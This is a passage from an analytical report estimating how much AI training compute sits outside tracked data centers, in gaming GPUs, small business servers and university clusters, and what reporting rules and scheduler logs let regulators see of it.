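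The next table shows how these rates affect the gaming share. Totals for AI chips in 2023 and 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which leave out chips sold before 2022. The 2026 and 2027 totals are projections from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The figure outside the brackets assumes that yearly sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the figure in brackets assumes that the whole stock grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. For gaming GPUs, the table uses the middle case of 16% growth a year.

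| End of year | AI chips (million H100-equivalents) | Gaming GPUs (million H100-equivalents) | Gaming share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 52% |
| 2025 | 20 | 8.6 | 30% |
| 2026 | 53 (66) | 10 | 16% (13%) |
| 2027 | 135 (218) | 12 | 8% (5%) |

In three years, gaming cards would have gone from four-fifths of the combined total to about a sixth, even though their own total grew by more than half. Assuming the slower growth rate for AI chips, the low and high cases give gaming cards a share between 9% and 25% at the end of 2026. In every case, the share roughly halves the following year.

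A shrinking share makes pooled gaming cards less likely to match the leading AI companies. But whether they could reach a fixed legal threshold depends on the absolute amount of untracked compute, which is still growing.

### Why electricity is a poor measure

People often describe data centers by their electrical power. Tim Sweeney, who runs *Fortnite* maker Epic Games, applied the same measure to gamers in 2026, after AMD and Meta announced a deal for up to 6 gigawatts of AI hardware. According to Zuhair, in *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, Sweeney put the PCs and consoles of *Fortnite* players at up to 30 gigawatts.

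Sweeney's figure of 30 gigawatts exceeds the combined 20.4-gigawatt capacity of the 99 AI data-center sites that Epoch AI tracks, but it covers every player's machine, not just those in use at one moment. As Zuhair notes, the game has 110 to 120 million monthly players, so 30 gigawatts works out to about 260 watts each, which is reasonable for a gaming PC under load.

Power draw is a poor measure of training capacity, however, because chips differ widely in how much computing they do per watt. An RTX 3060 draws up to 170 watts and delivers about 0.15 teraFLOP/s per watt in 16-bit training. An RTX 5090 delivers 0.36 and an H100 1.4. Epoch AI's data put Nvidia's newer B200 chip at roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 for 1,200 watts, or about 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt. Per watt, a B200's peak training speed is therefore about 14 times that of an RTX 3060. Consoles and PCs also use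 some of their power for the main processor and other parts that add nothing to training.

The size of the error can be estimated from OpenAI's data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supplied about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would supply 27 million. But if each of 115 million players had an average gaming GPU, together they would have only 4.6 million, about a sixth as many. The real figure is lower because many of the players use consoles.

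### Memory limits what each card can train

All the totals so far are peak speeds, and a card can't use its speed on a model that doesn't fit in its memory. In ordinary mixed-precision training, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the number that shows which way to adjust it
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter
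- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the training method uses to decide how large each adjustment should be

An 8 GB card can therefore hold the training state of half a billion parameters. That leaves no room for the intermediate results of the calculation, so the practical limit is lower.

| Memory | Largest training state (parameters) | Share of Steam machines' total speed in cards at least this large |
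|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 0.5 billion | about 95% |
| 12 GB | 0.75 billion | 68% |
| 16 GB | 1 billion | 42% |
| 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 8% |

An H100 with 80 GB can hold a model of 5 billion parameters for training. The European Commission's example model, with 3.8 billion parameters, would need about 61 GB, so it would fit on one H100 but not on any gaming card. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6,500 GB. That would fill the memory of 81 H100s, or of more than 800 cards with 8 GB each, leaving no room for the computation itself.

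Developers can fit larger models by storing the two running averages in 8 bits each, which cuts the memory requirement from 16 bytes per parameter to about 10 and raises the limit of an 8 GB card to 0.8 billion parameters. They can also move part of the training state to the PC's main memory, which is larger but much slower to reach, or split a model across several cards, which makes the cards depend on the connections between them.

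Memory speed is less of a problem than memory size. An RTX 5070 can read 672 gigabytes per second from its memory, or one byte for every 92 operations at its peak training speed. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, or one byte for every 295 operations. The gaming card therefore waits less for memory, relative to its computing speed. A small model on a single card could reach utilization within the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give for language models, though thin laptops that slow down when hot would do worse.

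### What slow connections cost

A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second is 360,000 times slower than the 900-gigabyte-per-second link between H100s.

Suppose an RTX 5070 trains a copy of a model with 600 million parameters, which fits in its 12 GB, at 30% utilization. If it processes 16,384 tokens per step, each step takes 6 × (6 × 10^8) × 16,384, or about 5.9 × 10^13 FLOP. The card finishes in a little over three seconds. In the simplest form of shared training, it then has to send its gradients, at two bytes per parameter, to the other machines. Those 1.2 gigabytes would take:

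- about a thousandth of a second over an H100's link
- about a fiftieth of a second over the RTX 4090's connection to its PC
- eight minutes over the home connection

The card would work for three seconds, wait for eight minutes and start again, so it would be busy less than 1% of the time.

The methods that Kryś and colleagues describe avoid most of this loss by letting each machine take many steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same card would work for about 26 minutes and then upload for eight, losing a little under a quarter of its time. Slower cards lose a smaller share because their steps take longer while the upload takes the same time, so an RTX 3060 would lose only about 11%. But the machines' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so exchanging less often may mean the model needs more computation to reach the same quality.

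After these losses, the world's gaming cards in the middle case could do roughly as much training as 4 million H100s running at 40% utilization. Cards with at least 12 GB of memory provide about 68% of the 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 6.8 × 10^21, if the cards outside Steam have a similar mix. At 30% utilization that falls to 2.0 × 10^21, and losing a fifth of the time to uploads leaves about 1.6 × 10^21. The same steps give about 2 million H100s for the low case and 7 million for the high case. All these figures assume that every owner of a suitable card leaves it running day and night on the same job.

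## Workstations and small business servers

Businesses also own GPUs that no public record ties to them. Some are professional graphics cards in workstations, and some are in desktop machines built for AI, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark. The most powerful are data-center GPUs in servers that firms run themselves. A fleet counts as small here if it has between one and a few dozen of these GPUs and its owner is neither a cloud provider nor an AI laboratory. Two eight-GPU servers that a bank uses for fraud detection would count, but the same servers wouldn't if a start-up rented them out, because the start-up would be a cloud provider.

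### Workstation cards and desktop AI machines

A workstation is a PC for professional work such as engineering design or film effects. Its graphics card often uses the same chip as a gaming card but has more memory. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 4000 has 24 GB, and its RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 shares its chip with the RTX 5090 but, unlike the RTX 5090, accumulates results in 32-bit precision at full speed. It should therefore train at over 400 teraFLOP/s, more than 40% of an H100's speed. The RTX PRO 6000's memory can hold the training state of a 6-billion-parameter model, which is slightly larger than an H100 can hold.

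JPR counts workstations but charges $3,500 for a single issue of its report, and its free notices give only percentages. Herrera's *Q1’26 workstation volume hits record level* reports that sales reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier. Sales then fell 16% in the second quarter, according to Herrera's *The workstation market softens in Q2’26*.

CDRinfo's *Workstation and Professional GPU Markets March Upward in Q4'13* put sales of professional graphics units at about 4.9 million in 2013, including those in laptops. If sales have stayed near five million a year and units last five years, roughly 25 million would be in use today. If they are as fast as the average gaming card, they would amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents. Most of that is already counted in the gaming total, because JPR's figures for add-in boards include workstation cards.

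Desktop AI machines are new and add little computing power so far. NVIDIA (2026) advertises the DGX Spark at up to 1 petaFLOP (10^15 operations per second), but that is a theoretical 4-bit speed with sparsity. Halving it once to remove sparsity and twice more to reach 16-bit precision leaves 125 teraFLOP/s, an eighth of an H100. Training may run at half that speed if the chip slows down for 32-bit sums, as gaming cards do. The Spark's 128 GB of memory could hold the training state of the European Commission's example model, which has 3.8 billion parameters, but training it at 40% utilization would take almost 50 years.

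Nvidia doesn't publish sales of the Spark, which has cost $4,699 since NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). At that price, half a million Sparks would cost about $2.3 billion, and they would have only as much computing power as 63,000 H100s. Sales of several million are hard to believe, because all of Nvidia's revenue outside data centers was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That figure presumably includes gaming cards.

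The DGX Station is much faster, at up to 20 petaFLOP/s according to *GTC 2026* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC. If that is also a sparse 4-bit figure, the machine would be about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in training. IDC expects such machines to play a much larger part in AI development within two to three years.

### Small servers, estimated from sales

Public data on servers are better, though they rarely separate small buyers from large ones. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, put sales of GPU servers at $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, at an average price of about $170,200, which implies roughly 510,000 servers. Peddie estimates that data-center GPU shipments rose 29% in the third quarter, to 3.75 million. That implies 2.9 million in the second quarter, or between five and six per server.

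A server's brand doesn't show who bought it, since Dell, the largest branded server maker, sells to both small firms and specialized AI clouds. The shipment data also miss some of the most relevant machines, because IDC classes a server as non-accelerated if its owner bought the GPUs separately and installed them later (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*).

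In the second quarter of 2025, hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies), other cloud providers and digital service firms accounted for 86.7% of spending on AI infrastructure, and all other buyers for 13.3%, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Global AI infra spending to hit $758B by 2029*. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) gives total spending of $153 billion for 2024 and $318 billion for 2025. If the 13.3% share applied in both years, buyers outside the cloud and digital industries spent about $63 billion over the two years.

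The computing power that money bought depends on the chips. Epoch AI found that H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU. Racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but each GPU does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so an H100-equivalent costs about $19,000. At those prices, $63 billion would buy between 1.8 million and 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

This is still far more than small fleets hold, since "everyone else" includes governments, national laboratories and large corporations. Tesla alone had 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025, equivalent to 15,000 eight-GPU H100 servers.

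### Small servers, estimated by subtraction

Another approach is to subtract the AI chips with known owners from the total sold. Epoch AI estimates ownership from Nvidia's comments to investors, analysts' reports and companies' spending on equipment. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it relies on data center capacity. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer clouds that specialize in AI (neoclouds), publishes enough about its GPUs and power capacity for a separate estimate.

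The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Its first row uses the 71% share that Epoch AI attributes to the five largest hyperscalers.

| Owner | Holding (million H100-equivalents) | Left over (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| Tesla | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| Chinese buyers, official sales | about 1.0 | 3.3 |
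| Chinese buyers, smuggled chips | 0.3 to 1.6 | 1.7 to 3.0 |

The official Chinese figure combines 0.4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia with about 0.6 million from Huawei. The Huawei part is a rough conversion of analysts' unit counts, and the table leaves out AMD's small sales to China. Epoch AI doesn't divide either Chinese category by company, and some of those chips are surely in small fleets. The safest upper bound for small fleets worldwide is therefore the 4.3 million left before the Chinese rows are subtracted.

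That bound has probably risen quickly. If the same share of all AI chips was left over at the end of 2026, the remainder would be about 11 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the middle estimate for gaming cards. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises nearly tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These sales made up 44% of its data-center revenue, up from about 31% a year before.

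### Why the remainder is only an upper bound

Most of the remainder probably belongs to large owners. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may hold the majority of Nvidia chips that it can't assign to a listed owner. At least dozens of neoclouds exist, though CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined.

Government-backed projects take another large part. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that strengthen a country's own AI capacity, and these made up about 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. Even if Nvidia supplied only 60% of the 13 million H100-equivalents sold that year, 15% of its sales would be about 1.2 million. Subtracting both this figure and the neoclouds' holdings would count some chips twice, because neoclouds own many of the sovereign projects.

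The remainder also includes chips that aren't running anywhere. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock, but it counts a chip as sold once it reaches a server maker, which may be months before a customer switches it on. Its figure for xAI mostly covers chips in operation, so chips that xAI has bought but not installed end up in the remainder. Retired chips also stay in the total, but they matter less because only 1.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold before 2024.

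Any error in the large numbers is proportionally much larger in the small remainder. If the hyperscalers owned 74% of the chips instead of 71%, the remainder would shrink by 0.6 million, or 14%. The sales total is also uncertain because Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's part by dividing revenue by estimated prices. Its model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold through October 2025, while a statement by Nvidia's chief executive implies 3 million. The model also gives 4.3 million H100s and similar chips, compared with a stated 4 million. Replacing the model's figures with these would add about 0.85 million H100-equivalents to the total. The remainder of 4.3 million is therefore an upper bound only if the sales data are roughly right.

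Subtraction also gives the wrong remainder if the list of owners is out of date. Anthropic owned almost none of its computing power in 2025, but Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, has since described plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of them to Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who left Anthropic off the 2026 list would count all of these chips in the remainder.

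### A working estimate

The two methods are at least compatible. If neoclouds own half of the 4.3 million, about 2.1 million is left for everyone else, which is within the 1.8 to 3.3 million range from the spending data.

No public source shows how much of this computing power is in small fleets. A quarter is a reasonable guess, since governments, research laboratories and large companies buy in much bigger quantities. That would put small fleets at 0.45 to 0.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

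IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts total spending of $497 billion for 2026. At the same shares and prices, small fleets would roughly double to between 0.9 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with a midpoint of 1.3 million. The midpoint would be about 0.5 million if small fleets accounted for a tenth of non-cloud purchases instead of a quarter, and 2.6 million if they accounted for half.

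Some evidence favors the lower half of the range. The share of spending on cloud and shared systems rose from 84.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to over 86% in the third, according to Fernandez (2026). Seminara and Fernandez also describe firms that buy servers for their own premises as cautious. The average GPU server cost 44% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which probably discouraged these firms further.

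### Why one server is worth hundreds of home PCs

An eight-GPU H100 server has about the same peak training speed as 200 average gaming cards. Its 640 GB of memory can hold the training state of a 40-billion-parameter model, 80 times as large as an 8 GB gaming card can hold. Fast links between its GPUs also let them work on one model together with little delay.

Business internet connections are often faster too. A firm that can upload 1 gigabit per second, 50 times as fast as the home connection in the earlier example, could send the gradients of a 30-billion-parameter model in the eight minutes that a gaming PC needs for those of a 600-million-parameter model. If the server processes half a million tokens per step at 40% utilization, 500 steps take about four hours. Stopping for eight minutes after every 500 steps would take up only about 3% of its time, compared with almost a quarter for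 the RTX 5070.

A server is also built to run day and night, while a home PC is often off or busy with a game. One owner can commit all eight of a server's GPUs with a single decision, whereas an organizer would have to persuade hundreds of gamers to get the same computing power and replace those who left.

Such a server is useful even without a distributed run. It could train the Commission's example model in about nine months.

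### What holds small fleets back

A firm that spends $280,000 on a server usually has work for it. Customers may depend on that work, so the firm can't hand the GPUs to an outside project for months. Spare capacity at night and on weekends is easier to lend, but a run limited to those times loses the advantage of long hours.

Security is a further obstacle. Epoch AI lists greater control and data privacy among the reasons firms buy their own chips instead of renting. A firm that bought a server to keep its data away from outsiders is unlikely to let strangers run code on it. Client contracts may also forbid this, and a breach would cost far more than most volunteer projects could pay.

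An employee who joined a run without permission would also have trouble hiding it. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts under full load, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1,275 watts of server power per H100. Colleagues would find the GPUs busy when they needed them, and network staff, which homes don't have, might ask about uploads of 60 gigabytes several times a day.

These obstacles are much weaker when management itself wants to take part, for payment or out of interest. The firm can then set aside the machine and change its own rules, though its contracts with clients still apply.

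### Ten thousand firms

If 10,000 firms each contributed one server with eight H100-class chips, they would together have 80,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is nearly five times as many GPUs as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At $35,000 per GPU, the servers would have cost $2.8 billion.

The servers' 80,000 H100-equivalents are only 0.8% of the 10 million in gaming cards, but the servers would lose much less of their speed in training. After losses, all the suitable gaming cards could do roughly as much training as 4 million H100s, and the servers could do 2% of that. About 110 million gaming GPUs have at least 12 GB of memory, so matching the servers would take some 2.3 million owners who leave their PCs on day and night, or about 230 for each firm.

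The 10,000 firms would hold about 6% of the estimated 1.3 million H100-equivalents in small fleets. Together, the small fleets would have about 13% of the gaming cards' peak speed. They could do about a third as much training as the gaming cards if every firm stopped using its GPUs for its own work.

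## University clusters and what regulators can see of them

Universities buy many of the same GPU servers as small firms but publish far more about them. Their researchers use workstations and servers owned by individual laboratories, campus-wide clusters run by the university, and national machines that they apply to use.

### What researchers can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The most common models were the A100, the A6000 workstation card and the RTX 3090 gaming card. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud GPUs. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the sample may not be representative. The responses also can't be scaled up to a total number of academic GPUs,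 because many researchers share the same ones.

*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) counted 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users and found roughly 74% of the capacity at four institutions.

American campuses differ even more, as the next table shows. In it, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, an RTX PRO 6000 as 0.42 and a Blackwell data-center chip as 2.5. The figures for Florida and Texas A&M come from *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The others come from UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025), Harvard's Kempner Institute, Columbia University's *HPC Cluster Footprint* and Montana State University's *Computational Resources*.

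| University | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Texas at Austin | over 4,000 Blackwell chips, announced in 2025 | about 10,000 |
| Harvard (Kempner Institute) | 424 H200, 384 H100, 144 A100, 192 RTX PRO 6000 | about 930 |
| Texas A&M | 760 of the H100 generation, planned in 2025 | about 760 |
| Florida | 1,120 A100 | about 350 |
| Columbia | 142, mostly A6000 | about 30 |
| Montana State | at least 46, including 16 H100 | at least 27 |

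More than 1,000 of the chips in Austin are for the university's own Center for Generative AI. Most of the rest probably belong to Horizon, a national machine that the university's computing center planned to open in 2026 for the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

Harvard's cluster would need about ten months at 40% utilization to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, if it did nothing else. Germany's JUPITER, the largest shared research machine in Europe, would need 12 days.

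### National machines and a world total

The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists GPU counts for national machines as of October 2026. The totals below come from those counts and the documentation for Jetstream2, an American research cloud.

| Region | Largest shared machines with Nvidia GPUs | H100-equivalents, including smaller machines |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Perlmutter (7,168 A100), Polaris (2,240 A100), DeltaAI (608 GH200) | 4,000 |
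| Europe outside Britain | JUPITER (23,536 GH200), Alps (10,752 GH200), Leonardo (13,824 A100), MareNostrum 5 (4,480 H100) | 47,000 |
| Britain | Isambard-AI (5,448 GH200) | 5,400 |

Each GH200 contains one GPU of the H100 generation and counts as one H100.

The American figure is low because the biggest US research machines don't use Nvidia chips. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has 39,200 AMD GPUs, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s at their stated peak speed. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, has roughly 60,000 Intel GPUs, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Finland's LUMI uses the same AMD chips as Frontier and adds the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s. El Capitan is faster than any of them but mainly serves the US nuclear weapons program, so it doesn't belong in an academic total.

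The computing power of China's national machines can't be converted into a figure for AI training. LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the world's fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 ranking, but it runs on specially designed 304-core processors, and its ranking score measures 64-bit arithmetic, not the 16-bit arithmetic used in training. The State of AI Report lists no machines in mainland China.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Basis |
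|---|---|---|
| Shared machines with Nvidia GPUs | 56,000 | published chip counts |
| Frontier, Aurora and LUMI | 70,000 | approximate chip counts |
| Clusters that universities run | 50,000 to 110,000 | extrapolated from the campuses above |
| Laboratories' own servers and workstations | 10,000 to 50,000 | guess |
| Total outside China's national machines | about 190,000 to 290,000 | |

The estimate in the third row assumes that ten more American universities have clusters the size of Harvard's and that another 170 average 30 to 100 H100-equivalents. Including Austin, the U.S. total is 24,000 to 36,000. The estimate also assumes that universities elsewhere own one to two times as much. The central guess for laboratories is 20,000 research groups with eight A6000-class cards each, which together would be about as fast as 24,000 H100s.

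Shu and colleagues give two figures that don't fit this estimate. They put the combined speed of American campus systems at about 50 petaFLOP/s, which would be equivalent to only about 1,000 H100s if the systems used A100s like Florida's. But that is roughly the sum of the few machines they name, not a national total. They also say that a Massachusetts data center shared by Harvard, MIT and several other universities has "tens of thousands" of modern GPUs. They don't break that number down by model, but if most are recent data-center chips, the true total could be near or above the top of the range.

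Even the top of the range is less than 1% of the AI chips that companies will probably have sold by the end of 2026, and under a quarter of the middle estimate for small business fleets. Universities' share has been falling. In the sample of large clusters behind Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by sector*, the private sector's share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI traced none to academia.

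### Public lists of clusters

The best-known list is the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of equations in the Linpack test. Participation is voluntary, so the list covers the machines that "happened to submit benchmark results" (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025).

LineShine shows how much a voluntary list can miss. It first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2026, in first place, and TOP500 (2026) reports no other big new system from China since. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 30 Chinese and 162 American systems on that list. The gap probably reflects differences in willingness to report as well as in hardware.

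A cluster doesn't need to be large to make the TOP500 list. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) puts the last machine on the November 2025 list at 2.57 petaFLOP/s. JUPITER reached 1,000 petaFLOP/s, or about 42 teraFLOP/s per GPU (TOP500, *November 2025*, 2025). At that rate, about 60 such GPUs would have been enough to make the November list, though the entry level rose again in 2026.

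The TOP500 test is a poor guide to AI capacity because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. Montana State lists a node with four H100s at 136 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit work and a node with two RTX PRO 6000s at 3.9. A university would need about 1,300 of those workstation cards to reach the list's 2.57 petaFLOP/s threshold, even at peak speed. In 16-bit training, the same cards would match about 550 H100s. A sizeable AI cluster built from workstation cards could therefore be too slow for the TOP500 even if its owner wanted it listed.

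Epoch AI built a list of clusters specifically for AI by searching news and web pages for terms such as "GPU cluster" and adding machines from the TOP500 and other public lists. It recorded more than 500 clusters, with their chips, owners and locations where known. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the list covered 10% to 20% of the world's GPU cluster capacity in early 2025. Coverage ranged from 43% of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. Epoch AI concealed the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures, partly to keep their owners from withdrawing information.

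Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters includes machines that opened after 2024 only if they have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. Harvard's expanded cluster falls just short of that threshold, and the typical campus cluster is far too small. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* page now marks the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to a database of large AI data centers, which is even less likely to include campus machines.

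### Records of purchases, electricity and exports

Regulators can use grant awards to find a cluster before it opens. The NSF publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of each award, so a grant for a shared machine is easy to recognize. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) describes a cluster at the University of Memphis that was paid for by an NSF grant and serves less research-intensive universities in the region.

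Research grants are less informative. An award for medical imaging research may pay for an eight-GPU server that the public summary doesn't mention. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from an NSF workshop, found that laboratories typically buy their own workstations and small clusters with grants to individual professors.

Procurement notices give more technical detail. The Massachusetts data center, for instance, asked suppliers to bid for three successive GPU clusters, due in 2025, 2027 and 2028. In the EU, public universities generally have to advertise equipment purchases of more than about €200,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU H100 server. Private universities in the United States usually don't have to advertise their purchases.

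A notice also describes a plan, which may change or be delayed. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced an upgrade of 1,920 Blackwell GPUs for the first half of 2026, but the State of AI Report found no confirmation that the chips had arrived by October.

The EU keeps a more systematic record of data centers above a set electrical capacity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report annually to a European database. Operators give the owner's name and contact details, the municipality, the installed power, the energy and water used, and the volume of data entering and leaving.

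Operators don't have to report how many GPUs they have. The regulation does ask for server capacity, but operators can take that figure from a table of processor models, so it is a poor measure of GPUs. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,275 watts per H100, the 500-kilowatt reporting cutoff corresponds to about 390 H100s, or fewer if the computer room also houses ordinary servers. One eight-GPU server uses about 2% of the cutoff. Operators report each physical location separately, so servers scattered across a campus aren't counted together toward the cutoff.

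The European Commission and the national government can see each site's report but must keep it confidential. The Commission publishes totals by country and for the whole EU on a public dashboard. Member states can extend the reporting duty to smaller sites, and Germany defines its threshold by a data center's connected power, according to the trade association EUDCA. A draft EU labeling scheme would keep participation voluntary below 500 kilowatts, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

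Export-license files name the buyer and the intended use, but they exist only for sales that need a license. A sale from an American supplier to an American university doesn't need one. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended licensing to much of the world, then told its staff in May not to enforce it, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. In March 2026 the department withdrew a later draft rule that called for worldwide permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). So there is probably no license file for most European universities. Where a file exists, it gives the chips' destination at the time of sale, and they may have moved since.

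### Who has to report a cluster

The United States came closest to a general reporting duty in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports from companies and other organizations that owned or were acquiring large clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the cutoff as 10^20 operations per second, with connections between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations would also have had to report.

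The proposal rested mainly on the 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Since the order was revoked, the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, so as of December 2026 it imposes no duty.

Universities would have seen little difference in any case, because the cutoff is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than four times the size of JUPITER and about 100 times the size of Harvard's cluster.

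The EU's energy regulation requires the owner of a mid-size cluster to report its electricity use if the site reaches 500 kilowatts. The AI Act does not require owners to register hardware. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to whoever puts a model on the market, and it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A European university might therefore have to report its cluster's electricity use but not the research model it trained there.

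British and Chinese law may impose their own duties, which cannot be inferred from the law in the United States and the EU.

### What scheduler logs record

A regulator who knows that a cluster exists still needs records of what runs on it. The best are usually those of the cluster's scheduler, the software that decides whose work runs when. A user submits a job, which is a program with a request for a number of GPUs for a set time. The scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough hardware is free. Slurm, a common scheduler in research computing, runs the clusters at Columbia, Florida and Princeton, among others.

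Every job runs under a user's name and usually under a project account, so that the computing center can enforce quotas or charge for time. Shu and colleagues describe databases that track projects, users, allocations and charges. A typical Slurm entry also gives the job's name, its start and end times, the machines it ran on and the number of GPUs it reserved.

An analyst can use these entries to set an upper limit on training compute. If a project reserved 64 H100s for 30 days, it can't have used more than about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilization it would have used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly enough to train the European Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters. Many centers limit how long a single job can run, so a month of training may appear as dozens of entries, which the analyst would have to add up by project.

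The log doesn't record what the calculation was. A protein simulation could reserve the same GPUs for the same month, and users name their own jobs. A project's application for computing time can help, since national facilities and some universities ask researchers to describe their work before granting large amounts. Beyond that, an investigator would need the program itself, its saved files or detailed measurements of the GPUs' activity.

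The computing center holds the logs, and none of the American or European rules described above requires it to send them to a regulator, so an investigator would have to ask each center separately. ACCESS, an NSF program that shares machines among American researchers, has a public catalog of hardware, such as the 360 A100s in Jetstream2, but the catalog doesn't list individual jobs.

### Whether universities are a blind spot

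Large academic clusters are unusually well documented. Jetstream2's *Configuration and specifications* (2025) gives the model and number of its newer GPUs, which are 96 H100s and 32 L40S cards. Columbia and Montana State publish similar lists for clusters equivalent to only about 30 H100s. Few small firms would publish such a list, but universities have good reason to, because researchers need to know what hardware they can request and funders want to see what their money bought.

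Many universities also encourage professors to put their GPUs in the central cluster. Shu and colleagues say about 70% of leading American research universities run "condo" programs, in which a professor pays for machines in the shared cluster and gets priority on them, while others use the idle time. Florida charges $1,200 for five years of priority on one GPU, whereas an H100 server costs $35,000 per GPU. Jobs on these machines normally go through the scheduler, so the university has a record of them.

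The evidence for a blind spot concerns hardware kept in laboratories. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s. Shu and colleagues left out installations with fewer than 100 GPUs unless they exceeded 100 teraFLOP/s, and in the university sector they looked only at centrally managed clusters. Their survey can't show how many GPUs are in laboratories, and no central list does. A laboratory server may also lack a scheduler. If five students share it and log in directly, there may be no lasting record of who used which GPU or for how long.

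University clusters are untracked, but they are less hidden than gaming cards in homes. US rules require universities to keep records of equipment bought with federal grants, including its serial number, location and funding source. A regulator with the power to demand those records could assemble a fairly good list from a few hundred universities. The list would miss cheaper items, such as a single gaming card, and equipment bought with other money.

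The laboratories' hardware is also a small part of the total. It amounts to 10,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 1% to 4% of the computing power in small business fleets. The documented clusters have several times as much computing power as the laboratories, so the larger gap in what regulators can see is how researchers use those clusters. Shu and colleagues suggest that universities let decentralised training projects use GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. They also note that many campus networks restrict outgoing traffic, so a project would often need the computing center's staff to help it connect.

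## Whether phones, laptops and AI PCs add training capacity

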